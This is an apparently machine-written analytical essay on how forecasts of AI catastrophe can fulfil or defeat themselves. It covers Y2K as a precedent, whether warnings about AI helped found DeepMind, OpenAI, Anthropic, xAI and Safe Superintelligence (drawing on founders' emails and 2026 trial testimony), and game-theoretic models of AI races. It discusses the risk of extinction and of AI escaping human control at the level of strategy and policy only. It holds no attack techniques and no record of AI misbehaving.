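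For example, three forecasters might all believe that the risk of an AI disaster is 30% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act. The first thinks governments have a 20% chance of acting, and publishes 25%. The second thinks they have a 90% chance, and publishes 7.5%. The third publishes 30% as a warning, without saying that it assumes governments do nothing. The three agree about how dangerous AI is, but their published figures make them look as if they disagree.

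Nobody seems to have measured how much of the real disagreement has this cause. A survey could measure it by asking respondents for both conditional estimates and checking whether they disagree less on those than on the unconditional ones. The condition does affect estimates, since the experts who rated AI risks under two scenarios in late 2025 put far fewer risks above 10% when they assumed mitigations.

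Conditional forecasts still influence people. A forecast of "30% if governments do nothing" is meant to make governments act, and its main advantage over a plain forecast is that it stays true if they do. But a loosely worded condition can remove this advantage. Suppose a forecast of 30% "without new regulation" alarms AI companies into adopting safeguards voluntarily. Publishing the forecast has then lowered the risk without regulation to below 30%.

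Such forecasts are also hard to grade. If governments act, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise, so a forecaster can exaggerate the danger of inaction without being caught. Forecasts of what will happen if governments do act are easier to check, at least over many cases.

Schubert also points out that a warning may not prompt anyone to act if everyone expects others to. "There will be a disaster if nobody acts" does not alarm someone who is sure that somebody will. An unconditional prediction of disaster is more frightening, because it implies that the expected efforts will fail. Authors who want action therefore have a reason to state their warnings as predictions, even though this makes their figures too high.

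### The Y2K bug

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year to save memory. In 2000 such a program could read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. During the 1990s people feared that power, water and banking systems would all fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) gives estimates of 300 to 500 billion dollars for the worldwide cost of preparing. When the date came, there was no serious disruption.

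Y2K passed without a disaster, either because the repairs prevented one or because there was never going to be one. *Y2K successful practice for AI alignment* describes both explanations and expresses the hope that preventing unaligned AGI will turn out more like Y2K than like Covid. Y2K is an encouraging precedent only if the repairs prevented a disaster.

The quiet New Year of 2000 is very weak evidence about whether the threat was real, because a country that made repairs would probably have escaped serious trouble either way. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a real threat and a false alarm are equally likely. Suppose also that a country that made repairs had a 95% chance of escaping serious trouble if the threat was real, and a 99% chance if it was a false alarm. Seeing such a country escape should lower the reader's probability of a real threat only from 50% to 49%.

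A country that made no repairs gives much better evidence about whether the threat was real. If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that it was, and a real threat would have spared such a country only 20% of the time, seeing the country escape should lower that probability to 17%. But if there is an even chance that the country had made the repairs, the probability falls only to 37%. Much of the argument about Y2K is therefore about how much repair work the supposedly unprepared countries had done.

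In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2004) relies heavily on evidence from countries that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. Some Western organisations advised people not to travel to these places, but they fared no worse than the English-speaking countries that had spent heavily. Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted, and that waiting to repair whatever broke, known as "fix on failure", would have been better for most systems.

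Italy is a weaker example than it first appears. Its Y2K spending in 1999 was about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. Thomas cites the number of telephone lines as a rough measure of how many digital systems a country had. Italy also got more for its money by starting late. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reported that repairs cost one to two dollars per line of code in 1996 but eventually only a few cents, because automated tools improved. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, adds that forecasters probably underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Some of that work only postponed the problem by setting clocks back.

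Bulgaria came closer to doing nothing, ranking last of 50 countries on the Center's spending index at 2 dollars. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) gives the usual reply, that poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. Quiggin accepts this for countries with very few computers, but argues that elsewhere old machines and old code should have made the problem worse.

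He also objects to the idea that countries that started late were saved by other countries' work, asking why Australia didn't wait too if that was possible. Waiting might well have been cheaper for a single country, but somebody had to find the faults and build the tools first, and the countries that started early were those most dependent on computers.

A comparison within one country avoids some of these difficulties. The United States had over 23 million small businesses. Many were unprepared, but few reported trouble. Quiggin takes this as proof that repairing systems only after they failed worked for these businesses. He is probably right, but they used banks, telephones and electricity from large companies that had made repairs in advance, so their experience is weak evidence of what would have happened if the large companies had waited too.

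### Evidence from before and after the date

Engineers could test for the Y2K bug by setting a computer's clock forward. When a Swedish nuclear utility did this in mid-1998, the reactor's computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. In a 1997 test at a Chrysler plant, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Thomas reports both cases, along with a fault that would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. These tests are stronger evidence of a real threat than the quiet New Year, although a list of the most striking faults will leave out the thousands of systems that passed.

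Inspecting everything in one organisation gives a fairer picture. Ross Anderson's *The Millennium Bug* (1999) reports on such an inspection at Cambridge University, whose 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges ran everything from hotels to particle accelerators. In July 1998, Anderson had put the chance of serious national disruption at 5%, lesser disruption such as failures of local utilities at 15%, indirect damage from business failures overseas at 60%, and no measurable damage to the economy at 20%. The inspection then found no bug that would have seriously harmed the university's operations if everyone had ignored it until January 2000. Anderson published this finding three weeks before that date, so it wasn't a product of hindsight. However, manufacturers had already helped by supplying software fixes for the university's expensive equipment.

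Fears about chips built into machinery were particularly exaggerated. According to the Senate committee, forecasters in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2–3% of these chips to fail, but tests later in 1999 suggested that only 0.001% would.

The faults that engineers missed show what some of the faults they fixed might have done. In January 2000, a computer system used in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate women's ages. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some who were at high risk were told they needed no further testing. Nobody discovered the error until a health visitor noticed that an unusual number of babies were being born with the condition. Waiting for this system to fail before fixing it would have been a bad policy, because nobody could see that it had failed.

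The evidence suggests that Y2K was a real threat to some large systems that depended on dates, and close to a false alarm for most small organisations and most embedded chips. The spending may have been more sensible at first than later. The Senate committee defends it based on what was known in 1998 and early 1999, while Quiggin thinks the evidence against it was decisive by mid-1999. Both could be right, since a warning that was reasonable when issued can be a poor guide a year later.

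Y2K only partly supports Schubert's argument. According to the Cooperation Center, outside observers made worse predictions than the officials coordinating repairs in each country, partly because they dismissed the officials' progress reports as self-serving. This is an example of sleepwalk bias, but forecasters were also wrong about the chips themselves, which would have made their forecasts too high even if they had judged people's response perfectly.

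The response to Y2K caused some of the harm. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury had said beforehand that lost confidence among businesses and consumers appeared to be the greatest immediate threat. The same warnings could therefore prevent the computer failures they predicted while causing a predicted shortage of cash.

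Few of the people who have judged Y2K were neutral. The Senate committee and the Cooperation Center were assessing a campaign they had helped to run, Thomas had led an international consulting business in Y2K repairs, and Quiggin had been a public sceptic since 1998. Quiggin argues that incentives favoured full repairs from the start, because anyone who recommended waiting would be blamed for a failure, while anyone who recommended full repairs could credit them with whatever went right. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, and its government's 17-page report on the programme did not compare costs and benefits. In *Y2K*, an essay for the 25th anniversary, Quiggin finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

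A warning about human extinction from AI would be even harder to judge. Engineers knew when the Y2K bug would strike and could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward, but nobody knows the date or exact mechanism of an AI catastrophe. There would also be no comparison country like Bulgaria, since extinction would not spare the countries that had prepared. Researchers could compare AI companies that adopted a safeguard with companies that did not, but only for harms short of extinction.

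## Whether warnings about AI helped to found the leading labs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the harshest critics of the AI labs, has warned for about two decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on X that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped the London AI company DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

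Altman may not have been entirely serious. He added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) mentions the possibility that Altman was trolling Yudkowsky, who had said he cried alone at night over OpenAI's creation.

Oliver Habryka had no such motive. He heads Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, a web forum where many of Yudkowsky's readers discuss AI. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) includes an internal message from January 2023 in which he wrote that ideas about AI alignment and the communities around them had played a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would have felt better about a world without the three labs, though he was quite uncertain. Lightcone then closed the Berkeley offices it ran for people working on risks from AI, partly because Habryka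 no longer trusted that helping this community grow was good for the world.

In its strongest form, the claim is that people who warned about AI made the danger worse. It rests on four premises:

1. Arguments about the danger of AI moved the founders, or the people who funded them.
2. Without those arguments, the labs would have started later, been weaker or never existed.
3. The labs sped up AI or sharpened the rivalry between developers.
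4. The resulting harm outweighs the good that the same arguments and the same people did.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the argument a 24% chance. Altman's post supports the first two premises. Habryka's message supports the first three and gives a more hesitant opinion on the fourth.

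### Causing, hastening and accompanying

Warnings about AI caused a lab's founding if nobody would have founded a similar lab without them. They hastened it if a similar lab would otherwise have appeared some years later. They merely accompanied it if the founders would have started the same lab at the same time anyway, and the warnings only affected how they described the lab.

Warnings' effect on whether a lab was founded can differ from their effect on when AI arrives. Warnings might have caused OpenAI to exist and still have hastened AI by only a few months, because Google was working on it anyway. If some level of AI arrives in 2030 but would have arrived in 2032 without published warnings, then the warnings hastened it by two years, whatever they did for any one company. The third premise depends on this effect on timing.

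Nobody can know for certain what would have happened in 2010 or 2015 without the warnings, but a few facts about each lab help to narrow down the answer. It helps to know whether the founders already wanted to build AGI before they came across the warnings, and whether someone persuaded by the warnings provided something scarce, usually money or a particular researcher. If so, it also matters whether anyone else was ready to provide it. Founders' statements about danger are better evidence if they were made before the launch, when the founders had fewer people to impress.

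### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis and Legg both had reasons to want to build AGI that did not depend on warnings about it. Hassabis had been interested in AI since he wrote computer games as a teenager, and he later took a doctorate in neuroscience to learn how the brain does what he wanted machines to do. Legg has traced his belief in AGI to Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he read in about 2001. The book forecast decades of exponential growth in computing power.

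Legg took the danger seriously. He discussed it in his 2008 doctoral thesis, and in 2011 he told LessWrong's readers that AI was the greatest risk of the century. But there is little sign that he started a company because of the danger.

The warnings, or at least the people who gave them, probably mattered more to DeepMind's funding. In August 2010 Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, an investor and one of the institute's main donors, and Thiel's fund became DeepMind's first large backer. Keach Hagey tells this story in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. Wired published an excerpt under a headline that credited the launch of the AI revolution to Thiel's relationship with Yudkowsky. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky's writing had convinced of the danger, was another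 early investor.

The story doesn't fully support Wired's headline. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to build superintelligence as soon as possible, and turned to its dangers only over the next few years. Many people attended the summits because they looked forward to superintelligence. An investor could learn from this circle that AGI was possible without coming to fear it, and excitement explains Thiel's investment better than fear does. Tallinn is the better example of someone who invested because he was worried.

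Yudkowsky therefore probably helped DeepMind start sooner. In 2010 few investors would have considered a company that had no product and aimed to build AGI, so without the introduction its founders might have needed much longer to raise the money, or failed to raise it. But his message that AGI was possible may have contributed more to this than his message that it was dangerous.

### OpenAI's founding emails

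OpenAI's founders left much better evidence, because their correspondence became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts the correspondence in order.

Both Musk and Altman knew the arguments about AI risk before they planned OpenAI. According to a reader's comment on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, both had read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about how a superintelligent machine could escape human control, and both met Bostrom at least once in 2015. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

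On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" and promised to support all regulation. A month later he proposed making safety a "first-class requirement" and spreading AI's power among individuals, which seemed to him the safest future.

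In November 2015 Altman told Musk in an email that OpenAI's planned bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that researchers' contracts would refer to this requirement. OpenAI has published its copy of the email.

Altman had also been preparing a public letter about regulation. In June he suggested holding it until the lab was under way, then releasing it with the message that the lab's work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. Musk agreed. The two founders thus treated warning about AI and building it as parts of one plan.

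These emails are good evidence for the first premise because Altman wrote them privately, months before the launch, and gave the danger as a reason for the project. Their one weakness as evidence of his own motives is that he wanted Musk's money and support. Musk had already said in public that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so talking about safety was a sensible way to approach him.

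The founders also wrote a good deal in the emails about winning. In November, Musk wanted to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google or Facebook were spending. On the day of the launch, Altman proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, because he had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to all of OpenAI's recruits. He reported that the recruits felt great, because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Concern for safety helped with hiring, so the founders had a reason to talk about it whether or not they felt it.

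Three weeks after the launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court documents warned Musk that giving AI research away would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse, and linked to a blog post arguing this. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, if only because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". The exchange took less than an hour. The founders understood the warning and accepted much of its reasoning, but did not change what they were doing at the time.

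### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business for their own profit. At the trial, held in Oakland in April and May 2026, several founders had to explain under oath why they had started the lab.

Musk testified that in 2015 he told Google's co-founder Larry Page he was worried about AI, and that Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's conclusion that this insult is the reason OpenAI exists. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), he also told the court that Google then had all the money, computers and talent, and that there was "no counterbalance".

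Altman emphasised a different reason. He testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he was explaining his unease at Musk's attempts to gain more control. This reason is less dramatic than human extinction, and it suited his defence, since his lawyers were arguing that Musk had sued because he could not run the company himself.

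Neither man mentioned Yudkowsky in these explanations, and the founders did not name him in any of their 2015 emails in the collection. If he was critical to the decision, as Altman wrote in 2023, his influence was probably indirect, through Bostrom's book and people who had read both authors. Still, Musk and Altman were on opposite sides of a bitter case, so their shared testimony that they founded OpenAI to keep AGI out of the wrong hands is stronger evidence than either man's account alone.

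KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* covers testimony by Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, about the February 2018 meeting at which Musk announced that he was leaving. Achiam said Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he was worried about what somebody else would do with it. When Achiam told him this was unsafe, Musk called him a jackass. Brockman recalled Musk saying at the same meeting that the most important thing was to catch up, and that there was no point in the "sheep" dictating safety if the "wolves" did not.

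Both witnesses had reason to make Musk look reckless, because Achiam's stake in OpenAI is worth more than 50 million dollars and Brockman's about 30 billion. But their accounts fit what Musk wrote at the time. In February 2016 he told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped".

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, offered the jury a simpler explanation of Musk's behaviour. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Savitt implied during cross-examination that Musk's safety concerns seemed to grow stronger whenever somebody else was in charge. The two explanations are compatible, because a man who trusts only himself with a dangerous technology will worry most when others have it.

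The verdict left all of this unsettled. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late on both of his main claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. They therefore did not consider OpenAI's defence that he had himself tried to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), and they did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. A court could have ruled on the merits, which concerned promises and money, without asking whether anyone had sincerely feared AI.

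### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Dario Amodei and six other former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. There is evidence that Amodei cared about safety well before then. Achiam testified that after his argument with Musk in 2018, Amodei, then a colleague, gave him a golden jackass trophy inscribed with an instruction never to stop being one "for safety". Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded more than a decade earlier that AI was dangerous, led Anthropic's first investment round, of 124 million dollars.

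Anthropic is therefore the clearest case of a lab that would probably not exist without the warnings. Its effect on how fast AI develops is harder to judge. Amodei and his colleagues had led the work on OpenAI's language models and would presumably have continued it if they had stayed. Their departure created a competitor to OpenAI, but OpenAI also lost experienced people.

Habryka worried that Anthropic's plan amounted to being "the good guys" and doing a lot of research on making AI more capable, so that it would have influence when AI became really dangerous. He did not think such a plan was doomed, but it depended on trusting the company's leaders. He wrote that without that trust, Anthropic was just one more player in an arms race.

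In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and registered xAI the same month. When he launched the company in July, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. Hagy (2023) observed that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a version that would not.

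Musk had other motives for starting xAI, and he could easily have founded it in 2023 even if he had never heard of Bostrom. He had lost a power struggle at OpenAI, and by 2023 AI was an obvious business opportunity. He set the company up to make a profit, although Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told the court that being for-profit creates "some safety risk" for an AI company and conceded that xAI has this risk.

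Sutskever and two partners announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. They said they would work on nothing else until they had built their first product, a safe superintelligence. In his reply to the warning of January 2016, Sutskever had already described how an unscrupulous person with enough hardware might build an unsafe AI that improved itself very rapidly. But by 2024 a scientist of his reputation could have raised money for almost any kind of AI company, so the warnings may have influenced what sort of lab he founded more than whether he founded one.

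| Lab | Fears on record from before the founding | Most likely role of the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Legg had written about the danger; Tallinn, an investor, was worried by it | Hastened the lab, mainly by connecting its founders with investors |
| OpenAI (2015) | Altman and Musk feared AI, and feared Google's control of it | Probably caused it, together with distrust of Google |
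| Anthropic (2021) | Amodei had supported safety efforts at OpenAI; Tallinn led the first investment round | Probably caused it |
| xAI (2023) | Musk had warned about AI for years | May only have accompanied it |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Sutskever had discussed unsafe superintelligence in 2016 | Shaped its purpose; he might have founded a lab anyway |

None of these founders seems to have acted on a published probability of catastrophe. The nearest thing in OpenAI's early emails is Musk's guess, in February 2016, that DeepMind's chance of building a true AI might not pass 50% within two or three years but would probably pass 10%. That guess was unpublished, didn't estimate the risk of catastrophe, and came two months after OpenAI's launch. Legg comes closest to having followed a published forecast, but that was Kurzweil's forecast of when computers would become powerful enough, not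 how dangerous they would be. The published work that helped to start these labs consisted of arguments and timelines, and most of the well-known percentages came later.

### "Someone less careful will build it"

Altman's email of May 2015 contains the reasoning that several of these founders shared: somebody is going to build a dangerous technology, the people most likely to build it are not careful enough, and so it would be safer if careful people built it first. This reasoning can lead someone who had no wish to build AI before reading a warning to plan a company that builds it, and a more convincing warning makes the plan look more urgent.

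A rough calculation shows when the reasoning works. Say that a careless developer is on course to build superintelligence with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and that a careful developer would run a risk of only 10%. A worried reader founds a careful lab, which has a one-in-four chance of getting there first. This lowers the overall risk by a quarter of 20 points, or 5 points. But competition also makes both labs hurry, which raises the risk. In general, founding the lab makes the world safer only if

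w × g > h,

where w is the new lab's chance of arriving first, g is the difference in risk between a careless winner and a careful one, and h is the extra risk from hurrying. Here w × g is 5 points, so the new lab does good if hurrying adds less than 5 points and harm if it adds more.

A warning can persuade readers to start a lab by raising their estimate of g. Someone who puts the risk at 3% with a careless developer and 1% with a careful one would expect the new lab to remove half a point of risk, a small benefit for years of work. Someone who believes the figures of 30% and 10% would expect it to remove ten times as much. Readers who think about h will raise their estimate of that too, but people starting a company tend to think more about what they will do than about how their rivals will react. Achiam was one of the few who raised this concern at the time, telling Musk that racing towards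 AGI was itself unsafe.

Founders can also misjudge g, because each has to decide that he is more careful than the others. Musk and Altman thought they would be more careful than Google. Altman and Brockman then came to distrust Musk, Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to work in their own way, and Musk returned to the field with a company meant to be safer than OpenAI. They cannot all have been more careful than everyone else. If four new labs, each founded to lower the risk, are no more careful than the original developer and each add 3 points of risk by making the others hurry, the risk rises from 30% to 42%.

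The reasoning also depends on AI being unstoppable. Altman told Musk that he had thought a lot about whether AI could be stopped, but he gave no argument for his answer in the email, and Musk did not ask for one. The belief that AI cannot be stopped may have been partly self-fulfilling. People who start labs because they hold it make AI harder to stop, since each new lab adds another company, along with its investors and staff, that would have to agree.

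People convinced by a warning can respond in other ways than building AI. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic because of the danger. Far more people must have read *Superintelligence* without starting a lab than after reading it started one. A history of the labs will therefore tend to overstate how often warnings lead to building, because it focuses on founders, who all chose to build.

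### Whether AI would have come as fast anyway

Even if OpenAI exists because of the warnings, they may not have much changed when AGI arrives. Google would have worked on AI without any of these labs, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. Neural networks had begun to win image-recognition contests in 2012, and computing was getting cheaper every year for reasons unrelated to Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

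How much a new lab speeds up AI depends on what is in short supply. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI was out of reach because the key ideas were missing, and that ideas come from top people, with large clusters of computers playing a less important role. If he was right, OpenAI could not have greatly hastened AI by hiring researchers from Google, because they would have had ideas there too. But Brockman testified that in 2017 he and his colleagues realised they most needed computing power. A new lab can add to the world's spending on computers even though it cannot, at least at first, add to the world's supply of leading researchers. OpenAI drew in Microsoft, whose chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that Google's advances had been leaving Microsoft and others behind.

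The best evidence that OpenAI hastened AI development is its release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Google already had chatbots but had kept them from the public. ChatGPT set off an investment boom, and Google released a competitor within months. Habryka suspects that safety researchers also contributed through their technical work. Some of them had developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make models do what people want. The method also made chatbots good enough to sell. He guessed that this work had caused a huge increase in investment and perhaps an arms race between Microsoft and Google.

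He also noticed that people who worry about AGI have been responsible for a very substantial share of the progress towards it, and took this as a sign that they had made a difference. But he acknowledged that the alignment community attracts intelligent people who are open to strange ideas, and that such people might have done well in AI even if they had not worried about AGI.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's leaders hoped to hold competitors back. Willison quotes an October 2022 email in which Altman told the board that a measure would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. If this was the aim, it failed within months. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* that Anthropic was soon seeking $5 billion and promoting its intention to outdo OpenAI. xAI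 launched the following summer.

The labs' effect on rivalry seems clearer than their effect on speed. In 2015, by Musk's account, Google had no serious competitor. By the time of the trial, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company were all preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was worth 852 billion dollars. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Musk's lawyers paid 5,000 dollars an hour as an expert witness, testified that the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI was a threat to humanity, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). He also testified that Google DeepMind, too, had expressed concern about being in a race it could not leave, according to PC Gamer. Without the warnings, there might have been fewer competitors for some years. But Facebook was already offering individual researchers 800,000 dollars a year or more by early 2016, according to Brockman's emails, so Google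 would not have been without a serious competitor for long.

The warnings probably brought forward the public release of powerful chatbots, and the investment that followed, by a few months to a few years. Nobody has a good way to measure this, and the effect may have been much smaller.

### Counting the good as broadly as the harm

Whether the warnings did more harm than good depends on what one counts. Habryka counted the founding of three labs, the growth of investment and the shortening of timelines. But if a book that Altman read in 2014 or 2015 is partly to blame for ChatGPT, it should also get some credit for the good that its other readers did, including building most of the field of AI safety. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI alone. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* would also carry less weight if people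 who took the danger seriously had stayed out of the labs. John Schulman, who signed it, was a member of OpenAI's founding team in 2015.

The labs should also be compared with whatever would have taken their place. If the first company to approach AGI had been a hedge fund, or a technology firm whose leaders had never thought about the danger, it might have had no safety team and no staff who would raise objections. Defenders of the early warnings consider today's leading labs much better than that. The size of the difference is open to dispute, since OpenAI began as a charity with a safety clause planned for its bylaws and became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

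Cowen thinks it is a mistake to try to separate interest in funding AI safety from progress in AI, because nobody takes much interest in the safety of something that isn't progressing. He called the people who predict doom the greatest accelerationists in practice, but unlike Habryka, he did not mean this as a reason for regret. His argument explains why safety work grew as AI improved, but it does not show that the warnings had to speed AI up, since money for safety could also have followed progress that Google made by itself.

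Yudkowsky's judgement is far harsher, and he has written that the launch of OpenAI damaged humanity's chances so much that nothing else its founders have done matters in comparison. If he is right, and Altman is right that Yudkowsky inspired the launch, then Yudkowsky's warnings did enormous harm by his own standards.

The harm from hastening AI depends on what people would have done with the extra time. Suppose that without the warnings AGI would arrive after twenty years, with ten people working on its safety throughout, and that with them it arrives after seventeen years, with an average of 300. The warnings would then have brought AGI three years sooner and raised total safety work from 200 person-years to 5,100. Safety does not increase in proportion to the number of people working on it, and governments also need time, which extra researchers cannot replace. But three more years would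 have helped little if almost nobody had known what to use them for. The argument that the warnings backfired is more convincing if other people would have recognised the danger anyway as AI improved, because the world could then have had both the extra time and most of the safety work.

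## Forecasts of an AI race and decisions to race

Sam Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI partly because they expected Google to build advanced AI whatever anyone else did. This was a race forecast, a claim that rivals are racing or will race to build advanced AI. Governments form similar expectations about each other. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a race forecast can come true because people believe it, much as the rumour about Merton's bank did.

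### A race that starts because both sides expect it

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the value of each outcome to the government choosing, on an arbitrary scale.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Both governments value mutual restraint most, at 3, and holding back alone least, at 0. Racing is worth 2 if the rival holds back and 1 if the rival races too. If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing only if q is at least 1/2.

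A government should therefore race if it believes its rival will probably race, and hold back if it believes its rival will probably hold back. Either forecast comes true if both governments believe it. Neither government has to be aggressive for this to happen. Even a government that doesn't believe a forecast of a race should race if it thinks its rival does, because it will then expect the rival to race.

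Restraint becomes harder as the number of rivals grows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and notes that people who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them. Suppose that a single racer is enough to remove the benefit of restraint for everyone else. If there are ten rivals and each is independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all ten do so is only 35%, too low to make holding back worthwhile.

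Expectations matter much less if the prize for racing alone is large enough. Suppose it is worth 4 instead of 2, because the winner expects to dominate the world. Each side then does better by racing whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer that neither did. A race forecast would be accurate but not self-fulfilling, because the race would have happened without it.

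*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, which it attributes to people who favour racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing raises several risks, that its advocates may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If they are right about the risks and the gains, racing while the other side does not is worth less than it seems, and the decision to race depends heavily on what each side expects.

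### Which dangers deter a racer

A published risk estimate can change these payoffs by convincing both governments that racing is dangerous. If the danger falls only on the side that races and lowers that side's payoff by D, racing is worth 1 + q − D, and holding back is at least as good once q reaches (1 − D)/2.

Extinction is a different kind of danger because a race by either side puts everyone at risk, including a government that holds back. Holding back is therefore worth only 3q − D(1 − q). Racing is worth 1 + q − D, so holding back is better when q is above 1/(2 + D). The next table shows the results for D = 0.5 when a government thinks its rival is 70% likely to race (q = 0.3).

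| Published danger | Value of holding back | Value of racing | Better choice | Lowest q at which holding back pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.30 | Race | 0.50 |
| Falls only on the racer | 0.90 | 0.80 | Hold back | 0.25 |
| Any race harms everyone | 0.55 | 0.80 | Race | 0.40 |
| Each racer adds D to a danger everyone shares | 0.55 | 0.45 | Hold back | 0.25 |

The same warning therefore deters a government from racing when the danger falls only on the racer, but not when any race endangers everyone. At these odds of the rival racing, the harm must be at least 0.4 to deter racing in the first case and 1.33 in the second. If the rival is certain to race, even an enormous shared danger does not deter racing, because holding back does not avoid it.

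A government's choice depends on how much danger its own decision to race adds. If two racers are twice as dangerous as one, as in the last row of the table, each government knows that joining would increase the danger, and the threshold falls to 0.25 again. A warning to a government that expects a race would therefore be more effective if it explained why a second racer adds to the danger than if it raised the estimate of the total danger.

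Taken literally, the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a government little reason to stop alone if it expects its rival to continue. It does give both governments a stronger reason to make a deal, because with a shared danger of 0.5, each gains 2.5 points instead of 2 if both switch from racing to restraint. The game also assumes that the racers can still enjoy their winnings, so a government would have nothing to win by joining a race that was certain to kill everyone.

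### What racers know about each other

Published models of technology races usually start with teams that are already racing and predict how careful they will be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the best-known one in *Racing to the precipice*. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, a team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level.

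In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having more teams, or more enmity between them, can make a disaster more likely. They were surprised to find that the danger can also increase as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own.

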